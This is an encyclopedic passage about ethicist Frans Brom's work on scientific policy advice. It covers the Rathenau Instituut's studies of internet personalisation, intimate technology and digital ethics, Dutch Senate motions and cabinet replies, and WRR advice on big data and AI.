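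Brom's later work, written alone, is more open about the ethicist's part in this. He describes ethics facilitation, in which an ethicist maps a moral disagreement for policymakers and the public, as "interpretive rather than neutral". In *Orienting Public Policy*, Brom (2026) argues that ethicists should improve the conditions for disagreement and not try to settle it. In the book's eighth chapter, *A roadmap for ethics advice for public policy*, he also expects them to draw on equality, dignity and the rule of law. Because these values are stated, readers can dispute them, which partly meets what Lucivero and colleagues ask for. But equality and dignity can conflict, and an ethicist may then favour one option simply by describing it first or most fully.

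### The chair of 2017

On 1 May 2017 Utrecht University appointed Brom professor of the normativity of scientific policy advice, a post he combined with his work at the WRR, according to WRR's *Professorship for Frans Brom*. "Normativity" here means the values and standards involved in giving such advice. The chair's central question is how the "rationalities" of science, policy and politics interact. Utrecht University explains these rationalities as ways of thinking and arguing. The chair also covers how democracies with deep moral differences should organise scientific advice, and what advising requires of a professional.

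In a speech to the European Commission's research service in December 2019, Brom described a series of translations, according to WRR's *Colloquium on evidence-based policy making*. Officials turn a public concern into a policy problem and then into questions that scientists can study, and somebody has to turn the findings back into evidence for policy. Meaning can get lost at each step, so providing evidence takes more than presenting facts.

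The European dispute over American chicken washed in chlorine, which Brom discusses in his 2026 book, shows how policymaking can bypass an ethical objection. Many Europeans dislike what the washing suggests about how producers treat animals and food. Trade officials turn that dislike into a question about import standards, and scientists then receive the narrower question of whether the treated meat is safe to eat. If they find that it is, officials take this as a reason to allow the imports, although nobody has considered the original objection.

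An adviser who notices the shift can point it out. This helps resolve misunderstandings between science and policy, but it helps less in politics, where people also bargain. A government may understand the objection and still accept the chicken in return for lower tariffs on its cars.

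## Applying the approach to digital technologies

Much of the digital technology that the Rathenau Instituut assessed in Brom's time was already in daily use. Brom spoke about the internet in Prague on 14 March 2013, at the first European TA conference in more than twenty years. Utrecht University lists his talk as "The precoded web and the way it shapes our behaviour". The conference proceedings, *Technology Assessment and Policy Areas of Great Transitions* (Michalek, Hebáková and colleagues, 2014), contain no chapter by him. The talk's title is close to that of a study the institute had published in 2012, so he was probably presenting that study's findings.

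The Rathenau Instituut's *Voorgeprogrammeerd* ("Preprogrammed", 2012) is a short policy brief on a book of the same name. Christian van 't Hof, Jelte Timmer and Rinie van Est edited the book. Brom is not among the editors.

### The preprogrammed internet

According to the brief, software has to select information for people because the web holds far more than anyone could look through. The concern is who makes the selection and for what purpose. Companies such as Google and Facebook earn their money from what they know about their users. Every click adds to a user's profile, much like an answer in a market survey. The company then uses the profile to choose what the user sees next and how the page looks, giving users what suits them as long as it also serves the company's commercial interest.

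This selection steers behaviour because people can only choose from the options on their screen. On a dating site, for example, users write their own profiles and may feel in control, but the site sets the categories and selects the matches. The institute called the wider pattern "mass personalisation", in which a few Silicon Valley companies tailor information to each person using categories they apply worldwide. These companies also try to keep users logged in to their own linked services, which makes it harder to go elsewhere.

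The institute considered it worse for people to lose control over the information they receive than over their personal data, because they may see only part of a public debate and think they have seen all of it. For example, two people might search for news about a national patient record in the week parliament votes on it. One has often clicked on health advice and gets articles about prescribing errors, while the other reads about computer security and gets articles about stolen files.

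It made four recommendations:

- the government and schools should teach people that software selects what they see;
- companies should show users their profiles and explain how these affect what appears on the screen;
- the government should encourage alternative providers;
- users should be able to take their content with them to another provider.

The brief explains how steering could work but gives no measurements of how much it changes people's opinions or choices. The remedies also treat users mainly as consumers, although the harm is partly to public debate. If one of the two searchers switches search engines, the other still sees only half the debate. Neither has much reason to switch without knowing what is missing. A list of the categories behind an advert would show why it appeared, but not what the software had left out.

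Brom also spoke about digital technology to professionals who were starting to use it. In November 2012 he gave a talk on doctors, patients and social media, titled "To tweet or to meet", at a doctors' meeting in Amsterdam. A year later he spoke at an education conference in Rotterdam on the ethics of learning analytics, the use of student data to follow and improve learning. The titles show his interest in how digital tools affect relationships of trust, but not what he thought doctors or teachers should do.

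### Intimate technology

In January 2014 the institute widened the subject from what people see on a screen to devices that measure and imitate them. In *Intieme technologie*, van Est (2014) described technology that is in us (a hearing implant), between us (social media), about us (a supermarket's record of our purchases) and like us (a chatbot). Brom's colleagues produced the essay. Van Est wrote it with help from Virgil Rerimassie, Ira van Keulen and Gaston Dorren, and the institute's director, Jan Staman, wrote the foreword.

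Van Est attributes the change to "NBIC convergence", the way nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science drive one another forward. Smaller electronics make better brain scanners, for instance, and knowledge of the brain gives engineers ideas for new computers. The essay also defends people's right to be *eigenwijs* (headstrong), including not always having a device monitor and coach them. Delvenne and Parotte want TA organisations to state such values openly.

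Brom is the last of six co-authors on *From Bio to NBIC convergence* (2014), a related report by van Est, Stemerding and colleagues for the Council of Europe's bioethics committee. The Rathenau Instituut summarises the report's findings as three trends: medicine is gaining new techniques, such as neuromodulation, which alters the activity of nerves; biomedical technology is spreading beyond professional medicine; and people increasingly use biomedical tools and data about the body for non-medical purposes.

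An example from the Rathenau Instituut's policy brief *Strijd om onze intimiteit* (2014) shows why the last trend matters. A sensor in a running shoe records how someone runs in order to coach them, but the same data could reveal the onset of dementia. A doctor who noticed the signs would have a professional duty of confidentiality, but a shoe company has no comparable duty. The institute therefore asked the government to reconsider ratifying the 1997 European convention on biomedicine, which the Netherlands had signed but not ratified. It also recommended a state commission on what intimate technology means for fundamental rights, like the one the government had set up in 1999 when the internet was spreading.

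### Two motions in the Senate

Parliament took up the subject in March 2014. In *Motie van het lid Ester c.s.*, Ester, Flierman and colleagues (2014) warned that combining the four NBIC technologies could have far-reaching consequences for privacy, citizenship and people's control over their lives. They asked the government to make lasting room for ethical reflection in its innovation policy and to report to parliament periodically. The Senate (Eerste Kamer) reports that it adopted the motion on 25 March, with the liberal VVD and the right-wing populist PVV voting against. Ester and colleagues listed the same technologies as the institute's essay, published two months earlier, but did not mention the institute. They may have read the essay, or the idea may only have been in circulation.

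The economics minister, Henk Kamp, answered more than two years later in the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2016). He praised the essay's description of people's changing relationship with technology and promised yearly reports. He also listed existing government work. In 2015, for example, the national research council had started 18 studies of social and ethical questions in innovation, each with at least one private partner. But several items were older than the motion, including a 2011 ethics guide for civil servants and a public dialogue on nanotechnology from 2010 and 2011. The letter is therefore better evidence that ethical work existed than that the motion had increased it.

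Kamp also distinguished technologies that raise ethical questions while scientists are developing them, such as genetic modification, from those that raise them mainly once they are in use, such as self-driving cars. This distinction helps decide which ministry should deal with a question. However, it could delay the debate on digital technology until a product is on the market. Brom and his co-authors had advised Europe to discuss values earlier, when setting its research agenda.

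In September 2014, Gerkens, Franken and colleagues (2014) used a second motion, *Motie van het lid Gerkens c.s.*, to ask the government to have the Rathenau Instituut study whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation. The government had told senators that a WRR study would cover the ethics. Senator Duthler explained in the debate recorded by the Eerste Kamer that the VVD, which had opposed the earlier motion, supported this one because the proposed study was broader. Only the PVV voted against it.

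Brom still headed the department when the Senate adopted both motions. According to *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Plasterk, 2015), the interior minister was still preparing the request in March 2015, with the institute's involvement. Brom left that August, before Kamp's answer, the institute's report and the government's reply to that report.

### Why the institute advised against relying on a committee

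In the report *Opwaarderen* ("Upgrading"), Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017) examined which problems researchers, civil organisations, regulators and politicians had noticed and what each was doing about them. Arrangements for protecting privacy were relatively well developed, but equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity received much less attention, and politicians seldom turned warnings about them into policy.

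Predictive policing shows how equal treatment can suffer even if nobody misuses personal data. Police send extra officers to a district where software predicts crime. With more officers there, they record more offences. These records raise the district's predicted risk, so the police send still more officers, while similar offences elsewhere go unrecorded.

Kool and colleagues concluded that an ethics committee alone could not fix such problems. They feared that ministries and companies would "park" difficult questions with it and wait for its advice. They also pointed out that they had already done the preparatory work of such a committee in their study.

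This was a marked change from the institute's call three years earlier for a state commission on fundamental rights, though the two bodies would have had different tasks. The commission could propose changes to the law, while an ethics committee would advise on new questions as they arose. Either body could be used to park an issue. The institute also had an interest in whether the country needed an ethics committee, because the committee's work would overlap with its own. That does not make its argument wrong, and its main proposals were for other organisations to do more.

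The cabinet replied in March 2018, three and a half years after the motion. In the reply, Ollongren (2018), in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, also responded to a report on human rights that the institute had written for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. Her response to the five actions that Kool and colleagues had proposed was mixed:

| Proposed action | Cabinet's reply |
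| --- | --- |
| A working group of several ministries to prepare a cabinet position | Agreed, with the interior ministry in charge |
| Stronger regulators | A bigger budget for the data protection authority |
| A formal agreement between government, companies and civil organisations | No commitment |
| A national dialogue | A broad dialogue on public values and human rights |
| Regular debates in both houses of parliament | No specific proposal |

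The cabinet planned to raise the data protection authority's budget by €7 million a year, nearly doubling it, although Kool and colleagues had found that privacy was already the best-protected value. A stronger authority can also help against discrimination, because European data protection law limits automated decisions about people. The same law gave users the right to take their data to another provider, as the institute had recommended in 2012. That right is of little use on a social network if all the user's friends stay behind.

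The institute had suggested studying a new right not to be systematically watched or influenced in secret. Ollongren disagreed, replying that the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights already protect people against this, and that data protection law covers companies. She had a point about the legal principle, but people who do not know that software is influencing them are unlikely to go to court.

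The working group also differs from the committee the Senate had in mind. Civil servants can coordinate policy better than outside advisers, but they usually deliberate in private. By the standard Brom and his co-authors set for ethics committees, the group could promote public debate only if the cabinet published its reasoning.

### Big data and AI at the WRR

The WRR published its report on big data, *Big Data in een vrije en veilige samenleving*, in April 2016, eight months after Brom became the council's secretary and director. The report lists him as secretary, but he was not part of the project group, which council member Ernst Hirsch Ballin led.

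The WRR studied the use of big data by the police, the intelligence services and agencies that fight fraud. The law mostly regulated how they collected data, for instance by requiring a specific purpose. Big data analysis often reuses information for a different purpose, so stricter rules on collection would remove much of its benefit. The council wanted to keep the existing rules and add stronger ones for analysis and use, which it considered essential if the government did not tighten the rules on collection.

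Suppose a benefits agency uses a profile to find likely fraudsters. The profile will fit some honest people and miss some dishonest ones. Under the WRR's proposals, the agency would have a legal duty to use sound data and methods and would have to be able to explain its results. It could not put people who fit the profile in the position of having to prove their innocence. The WRR also wanted to treat decisions as automated if an official formally makes them but always follows the computer's advice. This would close an easy loophole, though a regulator would need records of many decisions to show that the official always agreed.

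The WRR's advice was about the state and *Voorgeprogrammeerd* was about internet companies, but both focused mainly on what an organisation does with a profile once it has the data.

In its 2018 reply to the institute, the cabinet announced that it would ask the WRR for advice on AI and public values. The council was working on AI when a temporary committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on the digital future in September 2019. Two of its researchers, Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers, gave evidence (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek*, 2019). Sheikh warned that algorithms used in granting mortgages or in policing could easily exclude or disadvantage certain groups. Schrijvers applied the big data advice to AI, saying that the more serious the legal consequences of a decision, the smaller the margin of error should be. Brom did not give evidence there.

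### Neurotechnology in 2025

Ten years after Brom left, the institute again examined the overlap between medicine and consumer technology. In *Rathenau Scan*, Van Baalen, Edelenbosch and colleagues (2025) studied neurotechnology, including devices that let people control a computer with their thoughts. Researchers were testing early versions with patients who have ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, while large technology companies were investing in similar devices for consumers. Brom and his co-authors had told the Council of Europe about this movement out of the clinic in 2014.

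The scan also resembles the institute's earlier work in its method. Van Baalen and colleagues assess opportunities and risks in terms of public values, and offer politicians and policymakers options for dealing with them. One such choice might be whether to let a games company keep the recordings from a headset that reads brain signals.
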